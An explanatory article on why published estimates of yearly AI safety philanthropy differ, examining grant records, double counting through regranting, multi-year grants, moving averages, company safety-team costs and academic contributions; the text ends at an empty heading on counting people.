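# Why estimates of yearly AI safety philanthropy differ

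## What the published totals are and what they count

AI safety philanthropy is money that foundations, funds and individual donors give to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It excludes government spending and what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. The field has no official accounts, and the published yearly totals come from a handful of people who added up what they could find or guessed.

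Those totals differ, sometimes widely. For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million in his book *The Precipice*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later estimated about $50 million for the same year in a profile of the problem, which Hilton (2022) summarised in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. The gaps are wider for recent years. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, estimated $111.2 million for 2024 in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The entries in a 2026 digest of funders add up to roughly $540 million to $555 million for 2025, nearly five times McAleese's 2024 figure. The 2026 career guide chapter from 80,000 Hours, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, gives about $1 billion, nine times McAleese's figure.

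Part of the difference between these yearly totals is real growth. But some of it would remain even if they all covered the same twelve months, because the people who compiled them counted different things, and readers usually see the totals without the methods.

### Who gives, and how the money travels

Catastrophic risk, in this literature, mostly means existential risk, which Hilton defines as human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Either could happen by accident, if developers fail to solve the technical problem of making a very capable system safe, or through deliberate use, for instance in a conflict between states. Donors who worry about this pay for technical research, strategy and policy work, training, and office space.

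There are few large donors. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, is next in size in McAleese's ranking. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is about $25,000, compared with roughly $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, and much of the LTFF's money goes to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. Private donors also make one-off gifts, some of them very large and some anonymous.

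Some donors give directly to a research group, but often a donor gives to a fund, which picks the recipients, and a recipient may pass some of the money on again. Passing money on in this way is usually called regranting. In an early example, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which passed money on to a research centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seb Farquhar, who compiled the Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), counted that money once, under the Oxford institute, and warned that he might have counted other sums twice.

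In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made grants worth $6.67 million across all its causes. Anyone who adds up both funders' lists without subtracting the transfer risks counting that $3.1 million twice. The same problem can arise with government grants. McAleese notes that the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and that $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

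Timing causes trouble of its own, since a grant has more than one date:

- An **award** is a funder's decision to give a stated sum.
- A **payment** is the transfer of the money, all at once or in instalments.
- A **plan** is what a funder expects to give in a period that has not finished, or has not begun.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, $11 million over five years. A list of awards shows all $11 million in 2021, while a list that spreads grants evenly over their terms shows $2.2 million a year. Both are correct, but their 2021 figures differ by $8.8 million, which can noticeably change the total in a field this size.

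Some announced awards may also never be paid. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced tens of millions of dollars in AI safety grants in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt that November. McAleese counted only the grants up to August but cautioned that even this total could be too high, because some recipients may never have received their money.

Plans are even less certain. The LTFF planned to give $8.4 million in 2024, a quarter more than it had granted the year before, but that plan depended on donations that might not arrive. An estimate for the current year nearly always includes some plans, because nobody has a complete list of awards until the year is over, and often not until months later.

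### Why anyone wants a yearly total

Career advisers want an estimate of yearly funding to judge neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. They reason that one more person or dollar tends to achieve more where few are already at work. 80,000 Hours multiplies neglectedness by a problem's scale and solvability to decide how pressing the problem is, so an error in the funding estimate directly affects the ranking. Funders reason in a similar way. In Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said that the foundation bases its decisions on importance, tractability and neglectedness, and that AI had looked very important and mostly neglected by other funders.

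Donors use the totals to look for funding gaps. Finding such gaps was the stated purpose of 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which compared the money and people devoted to different causes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where resources do the most good. Its author, Todd, asked readers to treat the numbers as extremely rough. A few years later, after advising on an SFF grant round, Todd argued that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth and that Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including some Republican-leaning think tanks. A donor who wants to act on that needs a breakdown by funder and type of work, which most published figures do not offer.

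Critics of the field also care about the total because it helps them gauge how much influence a few wealthy people have over research and policy. The largest donor's share probably matters more for that purpose than the total.

Journalists and economists use the total to show how little the world spends. *Future-proofing*, an article DT Next syndicated from The New York Times in 2025, compared McAleese's estimate, rounded to a little over $100 million, with a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones had concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, or about $300 billion, could be justified, and actual spending came to 0.03 percent of that amount.

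How precise a total needs to be depends on the comparison. If spending were $1 billion instead of $100 million, it would still be only a third of one percent of what Jones had in mind, so a tenfold error doesn't change the article's point. An error that large matters more in the 80,000 Hours guide, where a chart gives catastrophic pandemics $10 billion and AI alignment and control $1 billion, a ratio of ten to one. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as intended, and control means safeguards in case they do not.) With McAleese's $111.2 million, the ratio would be ninety to one. That substitution is not quite fair, since the guide's figure can include government money and McAleese's mostly does not, and 80,000 Hours deliberately chose upper estimates for both problems. But readers who see both headline totals can easily make it without noticing.

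### The totals side by side

| Publisher | Published | Year described | Figure | Method | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Effective Altruism | February 2017 | 2017, as a forecast | $10.5 million; others quote about $9 million | Organisations' budgets | Groups working explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence, company teams included |
| 80,000 Hours | August 2021 | 2019 | About $40 million | Estimate from Open Philanthropy's grants database | Effective altruism spending on AI safety worldwide |
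| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Author's range | Spending to reduce AI risk |
| Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | August 2022 | 2020 | About $50 million | Rounded estimate | Reducing the worst risks from AI |
| McAleese | Updated January 2025 | 2024 | $111.2 million | Public grant records | Mainly grants by major funds for work on risks from advanced AI |
| Digest of funders | 2026 | 2025 | About $540 million to $555 million, adding its rows | Funders' disclosures and best guesses | AI safety grantmaking by eleven funders, three of which gave nothing that year |
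| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | None stated | About $1 billion | Order-of-magnitude estimate, set high | Government or grant funding for alignment and control |

The first row has two figures because Farquhar's article gives $10.5 million for 2017, while McAleese cites the same article for a total of about $9 million. The difference is about $1.5 million, or 14 percent of Farquhar's figure. Neither figure measures actual spending in 2017, since the article came out in February of that year. Farquhar called the 2017 data a very loose guess. The article's figure for 2016, the last completed year, was $6.56 million.

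The publication date in the second row is also misleading. Todd made the estimates for 2019 in early 2020 and published them, with a few adjustments, in August 2021. The $40 million is therefore a 2019 figure, and the field was growing between then and publication.

Ord's range is the least exact entry and perhaps the most candid. He used it to show that the world spends billions of dollars a year making AI more capable and tens of millions making it safe. The top of the range is five times the bottom, which is precise enough for that contrast but much less useful for measuring growth. Compared with the $40 million for 2019, the range is consistent with spending having fallen by three quarters in a year or risen by a quarter. The $50 million that 80,000 Hours later used for 2020 is at the top of the range.

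The last column shows each estimate's category boundary, which is its rule for which grants count as work on catastrophic AI risk. McAleese leaves out money for nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Farquhar also left out near-term policy, along with mainstream computer science that might turn out to be useful, but included rough estimates for safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2017 figure is therefore not purely philanthropic, whereas McAleese's total for 2024 excludes the companies. The 2019 figure covers the effective altruism movement's spending, so its boundary depends partly on who gives.

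Whether a total includes government funding can matter more than any of this. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (roughly $125 million) for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. That is more than McAleese's total for 2024. McAleese mentions the taskforce as another source of funding but leaves it out of the yearly sums. An estimate that combines government and grant funding, like the one in the 2026 guide, could include such money.

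The figures in the table differ for five reasons. Authors use different sources, and a public grants database can miss gifts that a funder mentions only in an announcement. They cover different years, or assign the same multi-year grant to different years. They use different definitions of AI safety funding. Some remove regranted money, while others leave it in and count it twice. Some also extrapolate from the part of the field they have data on to the whole, or from a completed year to a future one.

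## Totals built from public grant records

Several funders of AI safety publish lists of their grants, with the recipient, amount and date of each. The most direct way to estimate a year's giving is to add up the grants on those lists that concern AI. Stephen McAleese did this in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which first appeared in July 2023 on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong. McAleese updated it on 2 January 2024 and again in January 2025, and the figure of $111.2 million for 2024 comes from the last update. Much of the arithmetic can be checked, because copies of all three versions survive and readers questioned some of the numbers in the comments.

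### From grant lists to a yearly sum

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese set out to count funding for research on reducing risks from advanced AI, but the total also covers other work. Open Philanthropy's focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes grants to think tanks and training programmes as well as research groups. McAleese's figure of $63.8 million for 2019 must include a $55 million grant to a policy think tank. The grantmaker's classification therefore largely determines what counts as AI safety. One reader objected to this broad usage, arguing that AI safety is one branch of research and development and that "AI risk mitigation" would be a better name for the whole range of activity, including governance and activism.

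The first version covered Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF. The LTFF gets about half its money from Open Philanthropy, so adding up all the grants from both would count some money twice. To avoid this, McAleese excluded Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF and counted that money only when the LTFF granted it to others.

In 2023, the year of the $3.1 million transfer, the LTFF made AI safety grants worth about $4.3 million by McAleese's estimate. Adding the transfer to these grants gives $7.4 million, while McAleese's rule gives $4.3 million. A third method keeps the $3.1 million under Open Philanthropy and subtracts Open Philanthropy's share from the LTFF's AI grants. The transfer equaled about 46 percent of all LTFF grants, so $2.3 million of the AI grants would remain and the total would be $5.4 million. This is $1.1 million more than under McAleese's rule, and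 the difference is Open Philanthropy money that the LTFF spent on other causes, so leaving it out seems right for a total about AI.

The rule covers only one pair of funds, though. The LTFF has also received significant donations from SFF, and McAleese does not mention subtracting those.

The LTFF also funds work on pandemics and other risks, so McAleese had to estimate how much of its giving concerned AI. In the first version, the share was 53 percent of everything the fund had granted, or $7.7 million of $14.6 million. For 2023, McAleese put it at about two thirds, or $4.3 million of $6.67 million. At 53 percent, the 2023 figure would have been $3.5 million. The choice of share has little effect on the yearly total, changing it by less than $1 million.

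Whether one counts awards or payments matters about as much for this fund. In the LTFF's payout report for the eleven months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues recorded $6.29 million in recommended grants and $5.36 million paid out, which is 15 percent less.

The FTX Future Fund posed a bigger problem because, after the bankruptcy, recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August 2022. McAleese stopped counting its grants at the start of that month, which left about $32 million, or 27 percent of the total for 2022. Without that money, the 2022 total is $86.7 million, less than the $90.8 million for 2021, so the apparent growth between those two years depends on FTX having paid what it announced.

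By January 2025 the chart also had a category called "Other". According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the large amounts in it come from cryptocurrency donations, such as $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute. These are gifts to particular organisations, whereas the rest of the chart consists of grants by funds. A reader noted that the Future of Life Institute had itself contributed to SFF grant rounds. If any of that money came from the $25 million, the chart would count it twice, under both "Other" and SFF.

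McAleese left out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift is much larger than all the grants in the first version of the chart combined, which add up to about $379 million from 2015 to the middle of 2023. Counting it in the year it arrived would have made the 2021 total more than eight times as large, though most of the money would have been unspent. But a total that never includes the gift will leave out whatever the institute spends from it each year.

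Two readers tried to turn the gift into a yearly figure. One supposed that the institute could sell the cryptocurrency for $300 million and spend the money over ten years, or $30 million a year. The other assumed that the institute would spend 10 percent a year of a gift worth more than $500 million, or at least $50 million a year, and thought this would raise McAleese's total by half. A commenter replying to the first estimate doubted that the institute would spend anywhere near $30 million in 2024.

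The first version also had a second chart, which added about $45 million for 2023 from other sources. Most of that was McAleese's own estimate of what companies spend on safety research. Later versions list such sources separately without adding them up.

### Two tables for 2024

The LessWrong comments contain two different totals for 2024. The first is a forecast by a reader who made a table from McAleese's overview and a few other sources. The amount for Open Philanthropy was projected from past giving, and the Future of Life Institute's row used the ten-year assumption above. The table also included the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, with a note that it was unclear how many years the £100 million had to last.

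The reader first gave the total for the 2024 forecast as $169 million, then corrected the table after someone else pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million. The $20 million difference is an addition error.

In January 2025 McAleese analysed the grant data for 2024 and posted the second table, which comes to $111.2 million:

| Source in the 2024 table | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
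| Open Philanthropy and SFF together | $76.8 million | 69% |
| All other sources | $34.4 million | 31% |
| Total | $111.2 million | 100% |

The count is $77.8 million, or 41 percent, lower than the corrected forecast, but this doesn't show that giving fell short of expectations, because the two totals use different lists of sources. The two rows for the Future of Life Institute and the taskforce could account for most or all of the difference. The institute's row was worth $30 million. The taskforce's roughly $125 million would add about $42 million a year if it had to last three years, or about $62 million a year if it had to last two.

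The AI Safety Fund is one of the smaller sources in the second table. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with $10 million. The fund pays outside researchers, so it is closer to a grant programme than to the companies' own safety work, although a strict definition of philanthropy might still exclude it. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the first round of research grants opened in April 2024, and the forum announced a further group of recipients in December 2025. An estimate based on announcements would therefore put all $10 million in 2023, while one based on awards would divide it among later years.

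The totals for 2023 and 2024 are not quite comparable either, because the 2024 total includes sources that the 2023 total does not. McAleese's January 2024 version gives about $46 million for Open Philanthropy in 2023, $30 million for SFF and $4.3 million for the LTFF, or $80.3 million altogether. The 2024 total of $111.2 million is 38 percent higher, but combined giving by Open Philanthropy and SFF barely grew, from $76 million to $76.8 million. McAleese made both counts in January, so they should be incomplete to a similar degree.

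### The yearly series and the funders behind it

Another reader, while checking the calculations behind the chart on the EA Forum, posted the yearly amounts. They start at $1.2 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and then become very uneven:

| Year | Grants in the series |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $43.2 million |
| 2018 | $4.3 million |
| 2019 | $63.8 million |
| 2020 | $19.6 million |
| 2021 | $90.8 million |
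| 2022 | $118.7 million |
| 2023, part of the year | $30.9 million |

The comment doesn't name the funders, but the series almost certainly covers only four. For 2022, the first version of the overview gives $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from SFF and $5 million from the LTFF. These add up to $117 million, and rounding can explain the $1.7 million difference from the series. McAleese's totals since each fund began also fit. They are $307 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for SFF, $32 million for FTX and $7.7 million for the LTFF, which makes $376.7 million. The series total is $379.1 million, less than 1 percent more.

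Three of the four funders did not yet exist at the start of the series. The LTFF began making grants in 2017 or 2018 (the versions differ), SFF in 2019 and the FTX Future Fund in 2022, so the amounts for 2015 and 2016 are Open Philanthropy's alone. McAleese mentions elsewhere that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, more than eight times the series' total for that year. Some of the growth in the series comes from new funds opening and publishing their grants, and the early figures do not cover the whole field.

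The $6.56 million for 2016 almost exactly matches Farquhar's figure for the same year. This is probably a coincidence, since Farquhar added up organisations' budgets and included company teams.

### Spreading multi-year grants

In Open Philanthropy's figures, funding falls by 90 percent in 2018 and rises fifteenfold in 2019, but actual funding did not change that sharply. McAleese attributed the swings to Open Philanthropy's large multi-year grants. The series counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, so a single five-year commitment can exceed all the other grants from that year combined.

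The clearest case is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on security and new technologies. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch the centre. The foundation said it made the grant this large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. The grant accounts for 86 percent of the series' total for 2019. All other grants that year, across all the funds, totalled $8.8 million.

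Spread evenly, the grant is worth $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023. The total for 2019 then drops by $44 million:

$63.8 million − $55 million + $11 million = $19.8 million

The total for 2020 gains $11 million:

$19.6 million + $11 million = $30.6 million

As awarded, funding fell by 69 percent between the two years. With this one grant spread out, it rose by 54 percent.

Earlier grants were also still running in 2019. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. In October, it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). These two grants make up 78 percent of the series' total for 2017. The 2018 total looks so low because both recipients had already received their awards, although they still had money to spend.

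Another cluster of multi-year grants came in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million over three years for CSET, and the overview mentions the $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The following table compares the amounts as awarded, in millions of dollars, with two ways of spreading them over time. The last column spreads all five grants evenly over calendar years, starting in the year of award.

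| Year | As awarded | First CSET grant spread | All five grants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 20.7 |
| 2018 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 19.8 | 31.1 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| 2021 | 90.8 | 101.8 | 67.0 |
| 2022 | 118.7 | 129.7 | 144.9 |

When all five grants are spread over their terms, the totals for 2019 and 2020 are nearly equal. The same records can therefore produce a steep fall, a steep rise or no change between those two years, depending on how many multi-year grants one spreads over their terms. The last column is still rough because the four funds made other grants that lasted more than a year, and because a grant that begins in August does not pay for a full calendar year of work. Spreading CSET's second large grant by month would put about $5 million in 2021 instead of $13 million.

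Spreading the five grants affects the long-run trend less than the yearly figures. McAleese gave the average annual increase as about $13 million, and a straight line fitted to the series from 2014 (when it was zero) to 2022 rises by $13.2 million a year. After spreading the grants, the line rises by $13.9 million a year. Either version can be used to measure growth over the eight years, but the raw figures are a poor guide to any single year. Later versions of the overview still include the $13 million figure, although McAleese had added new years and donors by then.

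The grants to CSET also show how much a total depends on the focus area under which a funder files a grant. According to Open Philanthropy, the centre received another $8 million in January 2021, bringing its three grants to $101.9 million, about a third of the $307 million that McAleese found for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving up to mid-2023. The foundation filed the grants under risks from advanced AI because it thought well-informed policymakers would handle those risks better. A total for technical research alone would exclude them, leaving $8.8 million for 2019.

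### The moving average

McAleese's spreadsheet also smoothed the yearly figures with an exponential moving average. Each year's smoothed value is a mixture of that year's grants and the previous smoothed value:

smoothed value = *a* × this year's grants + (1 − *a*) × last year's smoothed value

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. A high weight makes the average follow the latest year closely, and a low one gives a flatter line. People often decide roughly how many years, *N*, the average should cover, then set *a* = 2 / (*N* + 1).

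The reader who posted the yearly series noticed that the spreadsheet gave the current year a weight of about 0.33 and the past about 0.66. The formula gives the current year a weight of 0.5 for a three-year average and 0.66 for a two-year average, so the reader suspected that McAleese had swapped the weights and given the newest data too little influence. The reader instead proposed weights of 0.571 for the current year, 0.286 for last year's smoothed value and 0.143 for the one before that.

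McAleese replied that a weight of 0.33 corresponds to *N* = 5. The spreadsheet had therefore been calculating a five-year average, which is a legitimate thing to do, though a slow one for a field that was growing quickly. McAleese changed it to four years, which makes the weight 0.4. Applied to the series above, the three schemes give these results, in millions of dollars:

| Year | As awarded | Weight of one third | Weight of 0.4 | Reader's scheme |
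|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63.8 | 29.4 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| 2021 | 90.8 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| 2022 | 118.7 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| 2023, part | 30.9 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 52.7 |

Smoothing affects the estimate more than the change of weight does. For 2022, raising the weight from one third to 0.4 adds $8 million, but the result is still $39 million below the grants that the funds awarded that year, because a backward-looking average lags whenever amounts are rising.

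Smoothing also gives different results from spreading grants over their terms. With a weight of 0.4, CSET's $55 million contributes $22 million to the smoothed value for 2019, $13.2 million to 2020, $7.9 million to 2021, and smaller amounts to every later year. The actual grant came to $11 million a year and then ended. The formula treats a one-year grant the same way, so it assigns money to later years even though the recipient may have spent it long before. Smoothing is useful for drawing a readable trend line, but for a particular year it is better to look up the terms of the largest grants, which are few enough that this doesn't take long.

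### Grants that appear late

The table's last row has a different problem, because McAleese first counted 2023 when the year was only about half over. That first total was $30.9 million, and the funds' totals in the January 2024 version add up to $80.3 million, 2.6 times as much. SFF accounts for $17 million of the increase, since its giving for the year rose from about $13 million after its first round to about $30 million by the end. Most of the rest came from Open Philanthropy.

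Even a count made after the year ends is likely to be low. Coefficient Giving typically publishes a grant within a few months of making it, and sometimes waits for the recipient's own announcement, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. An earlier policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, also mentions delays while staff worked through a backlog. McAleese updated the overview on 2 January 2024 with all the data then available for 2023, so many grants from that autumn had probably not appeared yet. If the database lacked the last three months and giving was even through the year, Open Philanthropy's total would have been about $61 million rather than $46 million. The $111.2 million figure, which McAleese also compiled in January, is likely to be low for the same reason.

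Some of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants were probably added to its database after McAleese counted them. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the grants in the same database by type in October 2024 and found $43.4 million of technical grants for 2023, excluding policy work and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave). McAleese's figure from nine months earlier, for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, was $46 million. That would leave only $2.6 million for evaluations and policy together, compared with $11 million for 2022. The two authors may also have classified some grants differently.

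The October count had the same problem with its latest year. It included $28 million of technical grants for 2024 so far, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Its full-year projection for the other types of work was $10.8 million, about what you get by scaling ten months of grants up to twelve. This implied a fall of 83 percent since 2022. But if entries take three months to appear, the list covered only about seven months, and the projection would be roughly $15 million and the fall about 75 percent. The decline is still very large, but a list downloaded in mid-2025 would give a better estimate of Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving than either of these counts.

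Later versions can also change the figures for past years. In July 2023, McAleese counted about $30 million in SFF grants since 2019, including the $13 million from early 2023 and $17 million from earlier years. In January 2024, the total was $53 million, with $30 million from 2023 and $23 million from earlier years. Dividing each total by the average SFF grant, which fell from $390,000 to $274,000, suggests that the number of grants rose from about 77 to about 193. McAleese had evidently added many smaller grants. Some of them came from Lightspeed Grants, another programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, which the January version includes under SFF.

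### Donors outside the lists

A sum of grant records is good at tracking a few large funders that publish nearly everything, and anyone can check it grant by grant. Its main weakness is that it leaves out any funder whose records the compiler didn't choose to include. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a grant of $2 million over 24 months for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, awarded in November 2019. The series omits this public grant because Hewlett is not one of its four funds, even though CSET dominates the 2019 total.

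McAleese left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, because it was a smaller funder and much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. That was a reasonable way to avoid counting money twice. But Longview has since grown, to $60 million in 2025 according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so a list of funders that covered most of the field in 2022 may not have done so in 2025.

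Some gifts do not appear in any public record. Wealthy individuals do not have to publish what they give, and McAleese could only guess that individual donors contribute at least $1 million a year. Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants but withholds a few, for instance where publicity could endanger recipients in sensitive political settings. It also keeps a separate database for each of its funds, so anyone repeating McAleese's count has to check for AI safety grants that appear in more than one.

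A total built from grant records is usually too low because it leaves out some donors, but it can be too high in a year when a large multi-year grant is recorded. These errors do not cancel out predictably. Grant records also contain little information about spending. Open Philanthropy's database lists the size and length of its grant to CSET, but only the centre's own accounts could show how much of the $55 million it had spent by the end of 2020.

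## Totals and checks built from budgets and staff numbers

You can also estimate a year's spending from the organisations that do the work, by adding up their budgets or by multiplying their staff numbers by the cost per person. Both methods include money from donors who publish nothing, but they also include money that isn't philanthropic, because AI companies, universities and governments employ many of the people in the field.

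### The 2017 count of budgets

Farquhar tried to count money when the work happened rather than when a funder announced a grant. The 2017 article covered self-described AI safety projects, plus others that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, Farquhar used its mix of projects to estimate how much of its spending to count. In 2014 nearly all the spending was at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The article counted more than 50 organisations by 2016, many of them university groups with a single small grant.

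| Year | Published total | Company teams | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | none | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.70 million | $2.58 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.60 million | $4.96 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $2.10 million | $8.4 million |

The article gives no ranges for these totals. The company column comes from the budget lines used to calculate the totals and covers Google DeepMind, Google Brain (then a separate research team) and OpenAI. Between 2014 and 2016, spending grew 3.7 times with the companies included and 2.8 times without them.

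Farquhar assumed that a company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. DeepMind had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016, which fits its budget line of $1 million. But most of them had only just arrived, so the company probably spent much less than that in 2016. Several company researchers had come from MIRI and the Oxford institute. Farquhar warned that someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in this model, even if they kept doing similar work.

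Counting money in the year the work happened, rather than the year it was awarded, changes the yearly totals a lot. The Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. About thirty small budget lines come from that round and total $1.75 million for 2016. If that was 37 percent of the money, the awards were worth about $4.7 million. A list of awards would put all of it in 2015, raising that year's total to about $8 million and lowering the 2016 total to $4.8 million. Spending doubled between those two years by Farquhar's method, but would have dropped by 40 percent if he had counted the grants when they were awarded.

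People quote both $10.5 million and about $9 million for 2017, probably in part because the lower figure leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The budget lines for that year add up to $10.07 million, including a guess of $1 million for the Center. According to Farquhar, that guess was only for the charts showing how spending was distributed. Without it the sum is $9.07 million, close to the "grand total" of $9.09 million that later writers quoted from Farquhar. The remaining gap of about $0.4 million, between $10.07 million and $10.5 million, is still unexplained.

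### Pricing the company teams

McAleese estimated company spending by calculating what the safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. The calculation multiplies team size by the typical salary, then doubles the result.

The factor of two accounts for everything an employer pays for besides salaries. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits add about 30 percent, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. To find a multiplier, McAleese looked at the tax returns of two safety research nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

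| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 to $15 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9 to $20 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2 to $32 million |
| Conjecture, a startup | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 to $5.5 million |

The model's total is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding up the last column gives a wider range, $11.9 million to $72.5 million. The model's range is narrower because McAleese used a tool that repeatedly draws random values from each range, and the values for the four companies are rarely all at the same extreme. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors are independent. But if McAleese defined safety teams too narrowly at one company, the definition was probably too narrow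 at the others too, and the real range is wider.

The multiplier is based on only two organisations, MIRI and Redwood. Using MIRI's ratio alone would give a total of about $26 million, and using Redwood's would give about $53 million, a difference that spans most of the published range. McAleese also didn't apply the rule consistently, since doubling Anthropic's median salary gives $720,000 per person, but the table lists $600,000.

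Team sizes have changed too. McAleese's 2025 count lists 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 10 at Conjecture. At the rates in the table, those 95 people would cost $48 million, 50% more than the original estimate. McAleese expected the original estimate to be low because companies probably spend far more on computing than nonprofits like Redwood.

### What universities contribute

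McAleese's estimate for universities runs from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The range is so wide because the lower bound counts only academics connected with effective altruism, while the upper bound also includes researchers outside the movement whose work might help.

McAleese thought that most university groups working explicitly on AI safety, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, got their money from funders like Open Philanthropy. Those grants are already in the totals built from grant records. Little explicit AI safety work remains without them, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how much ordinary computer science you include. McAleese's best guess was about $1 million, much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

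McAleese's figure of $11 million for 2023 includes $10 million from a National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of that programme, and subtracting its share leaves $8.5 million, most of it government money.

Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, had argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that the academic contribution was much larger. Leech noted that some work on making AI systems more capable, such as making them robust to noise, also makes them safer, and that some work on the safety of current systems may help with much more advanced ones. Academic AI is so large that even a small overlap could amount to more work than the specialist groups do.

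The model expresses the relevant share of academic AI research as:

relevant share = *C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*

*C* is the share of research on capabilities, and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. Leech multiplied the result by an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI, then assumed that a unit of their relevant work was worth 80 percent less than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

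To illustrate with invented values, suppose 90 percent of research is on capabilities and 10 percent on short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10 percent. The relevant share is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.9 percent. Out of 84,000 academics, that is about 1,600 people, or 320 after the discount. Leech cited a survey of the field in 2019 that included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. In this example, academia contributes nearly three times as much as those researchers, and it would match them if the relevant share were about 0.65 percent.

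One weakness of the argument is that *SL* appears in both terms of the formula, so the whole academic contribution is zero if work on today's systems turns out to be useless for advanced ones. Leech acknowledged this and warned that the model's average outputs were "not to be trusted".

Readers mostly objected to the discount. One thought that the central problems need research aimed directly at them, and that the specialist groups did about 70 percent of the work by value, which would mean a discount of about 97 percent in the example above instead of 80 percent. Another wouldn't have been surprised by a 98 percent discount for researchers who work on a relevant topic without the long-term problem in mind. A third compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals.

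The objections about the discount seem stronger than the case for 80 percent, which Leech chose to be deliberately harsh and did not base on evidence. Still, they don't justify leaving academia out completely when judging how neglected the problem is. They matter less for philanthropic totals, which exclude government-paid salaries.

### Counting the people

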